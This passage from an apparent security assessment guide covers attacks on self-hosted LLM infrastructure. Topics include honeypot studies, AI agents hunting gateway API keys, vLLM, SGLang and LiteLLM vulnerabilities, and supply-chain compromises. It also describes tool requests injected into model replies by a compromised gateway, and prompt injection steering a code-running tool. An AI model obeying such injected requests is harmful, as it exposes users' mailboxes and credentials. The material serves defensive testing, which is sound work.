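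Counts of exposed servers also depend on the period they cover. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a Shodan count of nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers and another study's count of 152,137. The smaller number is a snapshot. The larger one covers every endpoint seen over 362 days, so it includes servers that had since closed and could count a machine more than once if its address changed. An evaluator who wants to tell the insurer's board how many servers are open today should use the snapshot.

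### What arrives at an exposed server

Decoys are more useful for showing what happens to an exposed server. Elzer and colleagues ran four imitation Ollama servers, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran one machine that imitated 14 AI services. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys from Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection. The decoys in the first two studies had no real model behind them, so attackers could not use them for anything.

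| Study | Period in 2026 | Requests | Addresses | Requests that only took inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | 84 days, June to September | 290,887 | 2,793 | 79% |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 8 weeks, May to July | 24,192 | 2,342 | At least 64% |
| Lenhard | 4 weeks from late October | 426,832 | 11,312 | About 75% |

Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded the first probes within hours, and Lenhard recorded the first malicious request within five hours. A port opened for an afternoon's demonstration is therefore open long enough for someone to find it.

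Most requests were only for basic information, such as which models the server had or which version it ran. Some of this traffic comes from legitimate research scanners, but some probably comes from attackers. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* relays an assessment that about 80,000 such requests were a professional attacker's effort to build target lists. The request totals are also lopsided. In the Ollama study, a single address sent one decoy 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of all requests the four decoys recorded.

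The studies differ on what share of visitors go on to use the model. Lenhard puts it at about 6% of addresses, while in the Ollama study 1,013 of 2,793 (36%) sent at least one request to the main text-generation route. The mix of decoys may explain some of the difference, since Vectoral's decoys also imitated LiteLLM and vLLM. Most prompts in the Ollama study were trivial, such as a multiplication or a request to repeat a number, and Elzer and colleagues think the senders were checking for a working model. The researchers also recorded 172 instructions telling the model to pretend to be a more capable one. Someone reselling access under a false name might do this, but the study doesn't establish the motive.

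In a small share of the traffic, 45 addresses sent 3,832 requests to download models onto the decoys, and others tried to read cloud credentials and password files, fetch internal addresses or install software that mines cryptocurrency. Most of these other attempts used flaws in how the server handles requests.

The most elaborate attack in Hammouchi and Lenzini's study came from three addresses, which sent 601 requests to the imitation LiteLLM gateway. Each request tried to misuse a route that checks whether a tool connection works, and carried a program for collecting credentials. On a real gateway, the program would have searched environment variables for about 80 names associated with providers and other services, read configuration files, and tried to obtain the machine's cloud identity. It would have returned what it found in the ordinary reply to the request, so blocking outward connections,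 though worthwhile, would not have stopped the data from leaving. A second version, sent three days after the first, could also collect credentials from Microsoft's cloud. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports attacks on the same kind of route, so they were not limited to this decoy. Three addresses and one location are too few to estimate how common such attacks are.

### AI agents that look for gateways

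Attackers have begun to use AI agents for this searching. CJ Moses reported on the AWS Security Blog in November 2026 that MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoys, had captured requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source program for automated penetration testing. The requests, from 3 October to 5 November, included the agents' working memory from real attack campaigns, so Amazon could see some of what the agents were doing elsewhere, which ordinary scanning traffic rarely reveals.

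Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* says the attackers aimed to steal the keys that such applications use to call providers. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes agents scanning for any exposed gateway that holds keys, not just those two products. The evidence comes from decoys, so it shows what the attackers were trying to do but not how often they succeeded against real companies.

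The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) provides separate evidence that the tool works. It reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate. ARTEX relies on outside models because it has none of its own, so its users have an obvious reason to want other people's keys. For the insurer, the main consequence is that being small or obscure offers less protection than it used to, because an agent can examine an unfamiliar gateway without a person deciding it is worth the time.

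### Theft of model access

Thieves can test a stolen key almost immediately. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, planted canaries, unique fake secrets that raise an alert when someone uses them, on a group of decoys. The canaries looked like AWS credentials in a settings file left readable on a web server. Over six days, one operator using six Google Cloud machines stole 53 of them and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried to run the cheapest text-generating model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service. The operator's script used the names of well-known AI companies' web crawlers to look like many harmless visitors.

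Hammouchi and Lenzini also planted fake keys, but nobody used one in eight weeks. They note that such keys produce evidence only if someone finds them, whereas hrbrmstr had put the canaries in the files that thieves request first. The ten-second figure describes one operator, but it is a good reason to set limits in advance, because no administrator can revoke a key that fast.

Other people take model access without stealing a paid key. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chat websites and similar products into an API for other programs. They traced 1,588 routes from these projects to 64 services. On 304 of the routes (19.1%), the software could choose between accounts or rotate them, which spreads the use across several free allowances. Of the 62 services with terms available, 58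 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Of the projects, 93.0% were created in 2026, though some older ones may have vanished from GitHub when they stopped working. The study excludes paid keys and self-hosted models, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary key theft occurs.

Hou and colleagues mention a project that turned the customer-support chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, into a free model for programming tools. The insurer's assistant is behind a staff login, but a public version for policyholders would be easy to misuse in the same way. To test for this, the evaluator should call the public version's chat route directly, without the web page, and ask for something unrelated to insurance, such as a short computer program. The insurer needs to limit total use as well as use per account, because one person can open more accounts.

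A spending cap limits the loss when other controls fail. Suppose someone steals the insurer's provider key and uses 50 million tokens a day at $10 per million. That costs $500 a day, or $30,000 if nobody notices for 60 days. A cap of $50 a day would limit the loss over the same period to $3,000.

The insurer must set the spending cap on its account with the provider, because the thief can call the provider directly and bypass the gateway's budgets, which worked in the evaluator's test. The evaluator should confirm that reaching the cap stops the requests and doesn't merely trigger an email. At $500 a day, the thief would exhaust a $50 daily allowance in under two and a half hours, and a hard cap would then leave claims handlers without the provider's model until the next day. A separate provider key and cap for each application would limit the interruption to one application. The insurer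 also needs an alert when spending reaches the cap, so that someone can revoke the key. If they do so on the first day, the thief gets $50 worth of tokens instead of $3,000.

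## Testing how the model server handles requests and model files

A caller who passes every login check can still send a request that makes the model server fetch an internal address or run the caller's code. Most serious flaws in model servers fall into a few classes, each arising from a useful feature: opening images and videos, downloading files from links, passing Python objects between the server's processes, and following formatting instructions stored in model files. An evaluator who knows these features can look for the same flaws in software that has no reported CVEs yet.

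Suppose the insurer runs vLLM with a model that reads text and images, so claims handlers can ask about a photo of a damaged roof. Some of the clearest cases come from SGLang and LMDeploy, two other open-source model servers with similar features.

### Opening images, videos and tensors

Before a model can use a photograph, the server has to decode the compressed file into a grid of pixel values. Most decoding libraries are C or C++ code, and a malformed file can make such code write outside the memory it set aside.

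vLLM's CVE-2026-22778, which scores 9.8, combines such an overflow with a careless error message. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how the two fit together. When vLLM fails to open an image, its error message includes an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that attackers can't tell where to aim, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) estimates that this one leak cuts the possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8. The attacker then sends a link to a malicious video, and an overflow in the decoder for JPEG 2000 images lets them run commands on the server.

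The attack works on versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, and only if the server offers a model that accepts video. An API key doesn't prevent it. According to vLLM, the key covers only routes that begin with one of four prefixes, such as /v1. Another route, /invocations, runs the same model without requiring one. The filtering proxy in front of vLLM should therefore list the routes it allows and refuse all others, including any that a later version adds.

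New routes also undid part of the fix. The developers wrote a function that strips memory addresses from error messages and applied it in four places. Six days later, they added routes that imitate Anthropic's API but did not apply the function to them, and they left it out of two later additions as well. OSV lists every version up to 0.23.0 as affected. The leak alone scores only 5.3 because an attacker must combine it with a second flaw, but a scanner that checks only for version 0.14.1 will miss it.

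CVE-2025-62164 is a flaw in how vLLM handles prompts sent as tensors, the arrays of numbers on which models compute, instead of text. A sparse tensor stores only its nonzero values and their positions. A position outside the array can make the server write to the wrong part of memory, which causes a crash and may allow remote code execution. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) traces the flaw to PyTorch, the library vLLM uses to load tensors, which stopped checking positions by default in version 2.8.0.

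vLLM's repair switched the check back on while it loaded each tensor, but the switch applied to the whole process. If two tensors arrived together, the server could finish with one and restore the old setting before it had checked the other. Rapid7 gives 0.26.0 as the version that fixes this, and only servers whose operators have enabled tensor prompts are vulnerable.

The evaluator can check for all of these flaws without an attack file. Versions 0.26.0 and later include the fixes, and the insurer can leave tensor prompts disabled because its portal sends text and photographs. On a staging copy, the evaluator sends a damaged image to every route that accepts images and searches the replies for memory addresses.

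The evaluator should also test size limits on the staging copy. A tensor of a few hundred bytes can declare a shape that needs hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM rejects anything over 2 GiB. It also limits downloads to 256 MB and images to about 179 million pixels. Setting any of these limits to 0 turns it off, so the evaluator should look for zeros in the settings and send one file slightly over each limit. By default, a client can also ask for up to 16,384 separate answers in a single request. vLLM's guidance for public services is a limit of 64 or 128, and the insurer's portal needs only one answer per request.

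### Fetching addresses supplied in a request

CVE-2026-33626 is a simple case of server-side request forgery (SSRF) in LMDeploy. LMDeploy's image loader fetched any address in a request without checking whether it was internal, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), which links to release 0.12.3. An attacker needs a model that accepts images, permission to send it requests, and a worthwhile target that the server can reach.

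vLLM had the same fault. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) lists it as fixed in version 0.11.0, but the remedy it recommends is the list of permitted domains, which the operator has to fill in. A fully updated server without a list can still fetch internal addresses.

An attacker who can't see what such a server fetched can still learn which internal machines and ports exist from its response times and error messages. OSV also describes how an attacker could make vLLM call an internal management address, giving the surrounding system false load figures that cause it to add or remove servers at the wrong time. According to the advisory, the surrounding system can't easily filter this traffic because the server's legitimate requests look much like the attacker's. That is a fair objection for a large cluster, but the insurer's single server doesn't need to open connections once its model files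 are on disk, so a firewall can block any it tries to open.

However, a firewall on outgoing traffic doesn't control what the server reads from its own machine. In SGLang, the field for an image link could also return files from the server's disk (CVE-2026-15974). A link can also point to another program on the same machine. The insurer therefore needs the domain list as well as the firewall, and its portal should send the photograph itself instead of a link.

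To test this safely, the evaluator uses callback addresses, which are canary links to a server the evaluator controls. Each request contains a different link, so a recorded visit shows which route fetched it. The evaluator tries one link outside the company, one on an internal test machine, and one on a permitted domain that redirects to a forbidden domain. No test should link to the real service that issues cloud credentials, because a successful fetch could copy a working credential into a log.

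### Unpacking Python objects from messages

A large model often runs as several processes that constantly exchange messages. Python's pickle module makes this easy because it can turn almost any Python object into bytes and back. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warns that a pickle holds instructions for rebuilding the object as well as data, and that Python carries out those instructions as it loads the pickle. Anyone who can deliver a pickle to one of these processes can therefore run a program there before the server can check the message.

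In 2024, Oligo Security researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack loaded pickles from network connections that required no login. They then found nearly identical code in other model servers, all of which used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. They named the pattern ShadowMQ and published their findings in November 2025.

| Project | Flaw | Response by the time of the report |
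|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a data-only format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | No CVE at the time | Incomplete fixes |
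| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No CVE at the time | None |

Copying explains much of the flaw's spread. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both projects. The Hacker News (2025) calls Meta's flaw the root cause, but Oligo's report gives no specific evidence that vLLM copied it. The vulnerable function is built into ZeroMQ's Python library, so Meta and vLLM could have chosen it independently.

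A fix in one project doesn't repair copies of the same code in other projects. When an advisory appears for one model server, the evaluator should search the code of the insurer's own server for the same function, even if no advisory mentions that server. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. That count is a poor measure of how many servers were vulnerable, because a program can use ZeroMQ without pickle, and Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks.

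This kind of flaw has persisted in SGLang. Orca Security counted more than 20 places where its code loaded pickles. One was in a component for generating images and video, which accepted connections on every network even if the operator had specified one address. CERT/CC lists version 0.5.10 as the fix for that component, but researchers reported further cases in May and July 2026. In one of the July cases, CVE-2026-15969, an attacker could bypass a filter that blocked known dangerous objects. Such filters are fragile because an attacker needs only one dangerous object that the developers forgot to block.

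In CVE-2026-7304, the pickle arrives through SGLang's ordinary text-generation route instead, so a firewall around the internal ports doesn't help. The vulnerable feature lets a caller supply a function that adjusts the model's scores for each possible next token, and SGLang loads that function with dill, an extension of pickle. Antiproof, which discovered the flaw, notes that the feature is off by default but that SGLang's documentation recommends it for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, so an operator could turn it on by following the instructions.

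CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) says that a server is at risk only if it has both custom functions and image and video generation enabled, whereas Antiproof lists only the custom-function setting. Until testing settles this, an evaluator should treat any server with custom functions enabled as vulnerable. Neither report had a patch to recommend in May. Changing the message format wouldn't be enough, because the custom-function feature exists to run code that the caller supplies. The operator should turn it off or restrict it to callers who are already allowed to run programs on the server.

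### Why internal traffic needs authentication

Developers often leave messages between a server's processes unprotected because they expect that only those processes can connect. But the evaluator's earlier scan from a container beside the gateway reached vLLM's administrative controls, and an intruder in that container might also reach the ports these processes use. vLLM's documentation describes all traffic between vLLM machines as insecure by default. Even on one machine, PyTorch can open a port on every network the machine belongs to and accept connections without checking who is making them.

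The evaluator should list the ports that the running server has opened, then try to connect to each from a neighbouring container. ZeroMQ sends a recognisable greeting, so the evaluator can identify it and disconnect without sending a pickle. This test is needed because the documented defaults don't establish what is exposed. CERT/CC says the SGLang component behind CVE-2026-7301 accepts connections from every network by default. Antiproof says the code's default is the local machine only, but every serving example in the official installation guide changes it.

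If all the processes run on one machine, the simplest fix is to accept connections only from that machine. If they run on several, the operator should put them on a separate network and authenticate each message. NVIDIA uses HMAC, which adds a code calculated from the message and a shared secret. A receiver that checks this code before unpacking the message will discard messages from senders without the secret. It will still accept messages from a process that an intruder has taken over, because that process has the secret.

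A data-only format gives better protection because loading it doesn't run instructions, but the server also has to stop accepting pickle. A patch that CERT/CC proposed for SGLang tried msgpack first and fell back to pickle if that failed, and Orca Security pointed out that an attacker could just send a pickle. Limiting connections to the local machine made this fallback acceptable as a temporary measure. In July 2026, CERT/CC reported that SGLang's developers had begun moving to msgpack, but that pickle was still on by default between processes. Operators can turn it off by setting SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to false. In vLLM, the equivalent check is that VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION is still off.

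### Code inside model files

A model file can contain code as well as numbers. Most chat models come with a template, which the server uses to arrange a conversation into the single sequence the model expects. Many servers process these templates with Jinja2, a template language that can run Python code unless the server uses its restricted (sandboxed) mode.

SGLang's CVE-2026-5760 came from a route that sorts documents by relevance to a question, which a retrieval system might well use. The route processed templates without a sandbox. According to CERT/CC, an attacker would publish a model in the common GGUF format with malicious code in its template and wait for someone to load it. The code would run at the next sorting request.

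CERT/CC says servers on untrusted networks face the highest risk. But a server that outsiders cannot reach could also run the code, because an ordinary employee could send the request. The fix is to use the sandbox, and Wiz reports that SGLang later accepted a contributor's repair. The Hacker News (2026) compares the flaw with CVE-2024-34359, an earlier one of the same class in the llama_cpp_python package.

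Weight files can carry code too, because some older ones are pickles. PyTorch has a mode that loads only the numbers, but SGLang could fall back to the unsafe mode for files ending in .bin (CVE-2026-15976). Safetensors, a newer format, was designed to hold weights without code. The evaluator should also check who can write to the server's cache. vLLM loads cached files without verifying them, and some are in formats that can run code, so anyone who can write to a shared cache folder could run code on the server even if the model itself passed review.

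The insurer should keep approved model files in its own store and load them only from there. For each file, the evaluator calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compares it with the one recorded at approval. A familiar download address isn't enough, because its owner can replace the file. Someone should also read the template, which is usually short. To find out which routes use it, the evaluator can load a test model on the staging copy with a template that only adds a harmless marker word, then check whether the code behind those routes uses the sandbox.

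### Isolating the server process

Because new flaws will appear, the evaluator also tests what an intruder could do from inside the server. The server process should run under an account without administrator rights and be able to write to as few folders as possible. These restrictions limit the damage from flaws like CVE-2026-7302 in SGLang, which let a caller uploading an image choose a file name that led out of the upload folder, and so write a file anywhere the server could.

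The server should also hold few credentials. One SGLang status page could reveal API keys if the operator had set only the administrator's key (CVE-2026-15977). When vLLM uses Ray to run on several machines, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables, including cloud keys, to the other processes unless the operator excludes them. On a rented cloud machine, the evaluator should check the server's cloud role, the set of permissions the cloud company grants to programs on that machine. A server that reads its model from a local disk may need no role.

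Optional tools need the same scrutiny. vLLM has a tool that runs code the model writes, in a container that may still be able to reach the internal network. Prompt injection in a malicious document could influence that code. The tool is off by default, and the insurer's assistant does not need it.

Isolation can't protect requests the server is handling. An intruder inside the server process can read claims as they arrive, change the answers, and send stolen text out in ordinary replies.

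### Testing the insurer's server

The evaluator can combine these checks into one plan:

1. Record the exact version of the server and its libraries, and every setting that differs from the default. Compare them with the projects' advisories.
2. Build a staging copy from the same container and settings, with invented claims and no working credentials.
3. Allow the copy to connect only to the callback server, and send the test links, damaged images and oversized files.
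4. Block all outgoing connections and send the links again. Any recorded visit means that the block has a gap.
5. List the open ports and try each one from a neighbouring container.
6. Compare the model files with the approved hashes, and check who can change the files and the cache.
7. In production, list the folders, credentials and cloud roles available to the server, and remove those it doesn't need.

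Suppose the evaluator finds vLLM 0.19.1 with no domain list and one process port open to the gateway's container. The server also has a token for downloading model files, and the original map does not show this token. The table shows how much each fix would help.

| Repair | Images and tensors | Fetched addresses | Pickled messages | Code in model files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to 0.26.0 or later | Fixes the known flaws above | Not without a domain list | Fixes known flaws only | Fixes known flaws only |
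| Set the domain list and disable redirects | Blocks files from other sites | Stops fetches from unlisted domains | No effect | No effect |
| Close the process port to other machines | No effect | No effect | Stops messages from the gateway's container | No effect |
| Block outgoing connections | Limits damage | Stops fetches from other machines | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| Load only approved files | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops unapproved files |
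| Remove the download token | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |

The insurer can close the port, set the domain list and remove the token on the same day, since the model files are already on disk. The update needs a trial on the staging copy first. After the update, the evaluator repeats the damaged-image test on every route, including those the new version added.

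## Testing the gateways and workflow tools that hold the keys

A well-configured model server needs almost no credentials, but a gateway can't work without them. It has to recognise the portal's virtual key, log in to the database that lists virtual keys, and present the right key to the model server or the provider. The gateway stores four of the twelve credentials on the insurer's map, and its database holds the record of a fifth.

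| Credential | Usual place in a LiteLLM gateway | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's API key | Environment variable or key database | The provider's models, from anywhere, at the insurer's expense |
| Model server's API key | Environment variable or key database | The insurer's own model, from any machine that can connect to it |
| Database password | Environment variable, inside the database address | Virtual-key records, budgets and model settings |
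| Admin key | Environment variable | New virtual keys, higher budgets and possibly routing |
| Portal's virtual key | Record in the key database | Either model, within the key's budget |

Besides these credentials, the gateway holds any prompts it logs and its routing rules, which an intruder could edit to divert claims without stealing a key.

LiteLLM also has a salt key, which encrypts the provider keys in its database. The insurer's map omits the salt key because it doesn't give access to any interface. Penligent, a security vendor, lists it among the secrets an intruder could find on the gateway's host, along with the admin key and the database address. An intruder who takes all three can decrypt the stored provider keys, so the encryption mainly protects against someone who copies only the database.

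### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026, Microsoft described attacks on a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow system that prepares documents for retrieval, and a Kestra system that runs automated workflows. Of these, the insurer uses only LiteLLM, but its indexer does work similar to RAGFlow's, and many companies would run such an indexer from a tool like Kestra.

Microsoft has high confidence that the LiteLLM attackers "likely" got in through the exposed gateway, and the activity it saw fits a known pair of flaws. The attackers' program read the environment variables of the gateway's main process, picked out values with names such as "master", "token" and "password", and sent them away, trying other methods if one failed. Using the stolen database address, the attackers logged in to the gateway's database and copied its tables of model settings and virtual keys. They also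 installed software to mine cryptocurrency, removed other criminals' miners, and added their own login key to a service account. Updating LiteLLM would not have removed that key.

The RAGFlow attack began with what looked like a test for server-side request forgery. Several days later, the attackers were running code in the same service. Microsoft has high confidence that they probably entered through the exposed application. It has low confidence about which flaw let them run code, and names several candidates. The attackers changed a startup file so that RAGFlow loaded their code each time it started. Whenever an administrator entered a provider key, that code copied the key, the model's name and the provider's address. An administrator who responded to the theft by entering a new key would have given the attackers that one too. The operator therefore has to rebuild such a system from clean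 files before replacing any keys.

In the Kestra case, Microsoft writes with high confidence that the attackers used CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that lets an attacker skip the login. Its summary of the three cases is more cautious and mentions the flaw only as relevant background. The attackers submitted a workflow that opened a command shell. The Kestra container had access to the Docker socket, which lets a program control the other containers on a machine. The attackers used the socket to read those containers' environment variables, which can include cloud keys and database passwords. They also installed a miner and later stored collected data in Kestra's own key-value store, which left fewer separate files for an investigator to find. If the insurer ran its gateway on the same machine as such a tool, an intruder could take the gateway's keys without attacking the gateway.

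According to Microsoft, the attackers in these cases wanted credentials, lasting access and free computing power. Only the search for credentials clearly appears in all three cases. Microsoft found no miner in the RAGFlow system, and the lasting access it describes in Kestra consists mainly of a miner that kept running after the shell closed. Some attackers know these products well, since their programs went straight to LiteLLM's key tables and to the RAGFlow function that saves provider settings. But we can't tell how common such attacks are from three cases chosen by a company that sells detection software.

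The evaluator can check the insurer's machines for the conditions and traces involved:

- Containers that can use the Docker socket. Few have a good reason to.
- Changed startup files, which the evaluator finds by comparing the running container with the image it came from.
- Login keys and scheduled tasks under the gateway's service account that no administrator recognises.
- Shells, download tools or unfamiliar Python programs that the gateway's process has started.
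- Outgoing connections to anything other than the gateway's database, model server, provider and logging tools.

### How a flaw for key holders became open to anyone

The first of the two flaws in the LiteLLM case is CVE-2026-42271. LiteLLM has two routes that let a user test an MCP server before adding it. Some MCP servers run as local programs, so the test routes accept a command and LiteLLM runs it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that any valid key, including an ordinary user's, was enough to use these routes. Version 1.83.7 restricts both to administrators.

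The other flaw, CVE-2026-48710, is in Starlette, the web framework under LiteLLM. A web request contains a host name and, separately, a path. Starlette joined the two to rebuild the full address, and a malformed host name could change which part counted as the path. Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710* explains that security checks based on the rebuilt address could fail as a result.

LiteLLM's login check used the rebuilt address, but the code that carried out the request used the original path. A caller without a key could therefore make the check examine a route that needed no key while the gateway ran the test route, which let the caller run a command. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* rates the combination 10.0 for severity, though the Starlette flaw scores only 6.5 on its own. An insurer that fixed only flaws scored 7 or above would have left the Starlette flaw unfixed.

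In April, LiteLLM's developers had said that a related flaw on the same test routes could not be exploited without a valid key, which was fair at the time. Researchers published the Starlette flaw on 26 May, and by 1 June Horizon3.ai had confirmed that the two worked together. With attackers already exploiting CVE-2026-42271, the US cybersecurity agency CISA set federal agencies a deadline in June to fix it. An evaluator who lowers a flaw's priority because it needs a login should record that reason, so that someone reconsiders the decision when a way around the login appears.

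Horizon3.ai recommends LiteLLM 1.83.7 or later together with Starlette 1.0.1 or later. Updating LiteLLM to 1.83.7 but keeping an old Starlette would close the command route but could leave other administrative routes open. NVD's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) lists LiteLLM's faulty login check as a separate flaw, fixed in 1.84.0. According to LiteLLM, the bypass required, among other conditions, that the gateway be reachable with an arbitrary host name. The insurer can therefore put the gateway behind a proxy that accepts only its own host name. To test this on the staging copy, the evaluator sends requests with a wrong host name and with a malformed one, and confirms that neither appears in the gateway's log.

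### Choosing a safe version

Several other LiteLLM flaws from 2026 were fixed in different versions. CVE-2026-42208 is an SQL injection in the code that checks keys, which processes a key before the gateway can reject it. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports two flaws that the security company Check Point described in October. One is the missing permission check that Zenity Labs also wrote about. The other is a server-side request forgery that redirects the gateway's own requests, exposing provider keys. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three more flaws that an ordinary user can combine to become an administrator and then run code on the server.

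| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208, SQL injection | A connection to the gateway | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271, commands through test routes | Any valid key | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-35029, missing permission check | Any account | 1.83.0 (LiteLLM) or 1.83.9 (Check Point) |
| CVE-2026-59823, redirected requests | Any account | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-47101, -47102 and -40217, Obsidian's combination | An ordinary account | 1.83.14-stable |
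| CVE-2026-59822, made-up strings accepted as keys | A connection to the MCP route | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-49468, host-name bypass | A connection, under certain conditions | 1.84.0 |

An operator who followed only the June warning could have stopped at 1.83.7. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* reports that versions 1.83.7 to 1.83.13 remain fully exposed to Obsidian's combination. The lowest version that covers every row is 1.84.0, and LiteLLM's developers improved the host-name fix further in 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2. More fixes are coming from a review by the security company Trail of Bits. The developers plan to put the most severe ones in a private registry first, so companies without access will run vulnerable versions for a while. The evaluator should ask whether the insurer has access.

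Obsidian also showed that an intruder in the gateway can add tool requests to the model's replies, and used this to attack the coding agent Claude Code. On the insurer's map, this extends the gateway's reach to the mail system. The gateway holds no credential for that system, but an intruder could add a mailbox search to a reply. The portal would run the search with its own token and add the results to the next prompt, which the intruder could read. Commercial routers are in the same position. To test whether the portal would stop this, the evaluator can replace the staging gateway with a small test server that returns such a request when a handler has asked only about a roof. The portal should at least refuse to run tools that the current task doesn't need.

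### The compromised packages of March 2026

Updating protects against known flaws, but twice in 2026 the update itself was malicious. LiteLLM is distributed through the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to a publishing token exposed through the compromise of Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their build process. On 24 March, the attackers used their access to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the developers' normal release process.

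Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 both contained a program that stole credentials, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). It searched for environment variables, login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens (which control groups of containers) and database passwords, then encrypted them and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's. In 1.82.7 the code was in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which Python processes each time it starts, so the theft could begin even when nobody ran LiteLLM. Users of the official container image were safe because its developers had pinned their dependencies to exact versions.

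Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's developers say about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but a timeline from the security firm Integrity360 says PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. The insurer should use the longest window when deciding whether to replace keys. LiteLLM's developers tell anyone who installed or upgraded between 10:39 and 16:00 to check.

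Estimates of the number of victims differ even more, mainly because they count different things. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, based on PyPI's records. Automated build systems can download the same package many times, so the number of affected companies was probably much lower. If the packages were available for three hours, the count misses some downloads. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had not pinned it to safe versions.

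The largest figures come from the security company CloudSEK, which lists more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, according to CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*. CloudSEK warns that these were possibly exposed, not necessarily broken into. Another firm, SOCRadar, says the earlier Trivy attack had already affected 95% of the organisations. The stolen records date from 19 to 24 March, which fits SOCRadar's explanation better than a theft that began on the 24th. If both firms are right, the LiteLLM attack added only about 125 organisations. Australian police estimate that the attackers' whole campaign affected more than 1,000 organisations and stole 500,000 credentials, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. The police estimate of organisations affected by the whole campaign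 is less than half of CloudSEK's figure for one part of it, so neither is a reliable count of LiteLLM's victims.

Security researchers attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, quotes a description of the group's method as a cycle in which it puts malware in a programming tool, steals publishing credentials from other developers who use it, and puts malware in their tools too. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that on 26 August police in Western Australia charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences, which are still allegations.

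### An exposed admin key and the October release

LiteLLM's second compromise began with an old admin key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the sequence:

1. On 27 May, someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public code repository. It contained the admin key of an experimental system for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the admin key.
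2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the experimental system. There the attacker found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account, which gave control over all its code repositories.
3. The attacker ran programs in the build system to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off protections on the release repository and pointed it at malicious code. One stolen identity started the release and another approved it.

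The company normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to release fixes faster. Wang notes that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. The damage came from how much a seemingly unimportant key could reach. The evaluator's procedure for computing reach would have revealed the connection if someone had included the experimental system in the map.

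The malicious code in version 1.107.0 also ran whenever Python started. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists provider keys from the gateway's database among the data the code stole. The release was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and this time the official container images were infected too, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable". The company's own release process had built and signed the images, so they would have passed a signature check.

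Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could run. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

### Finding where secrets are while the gateway runs

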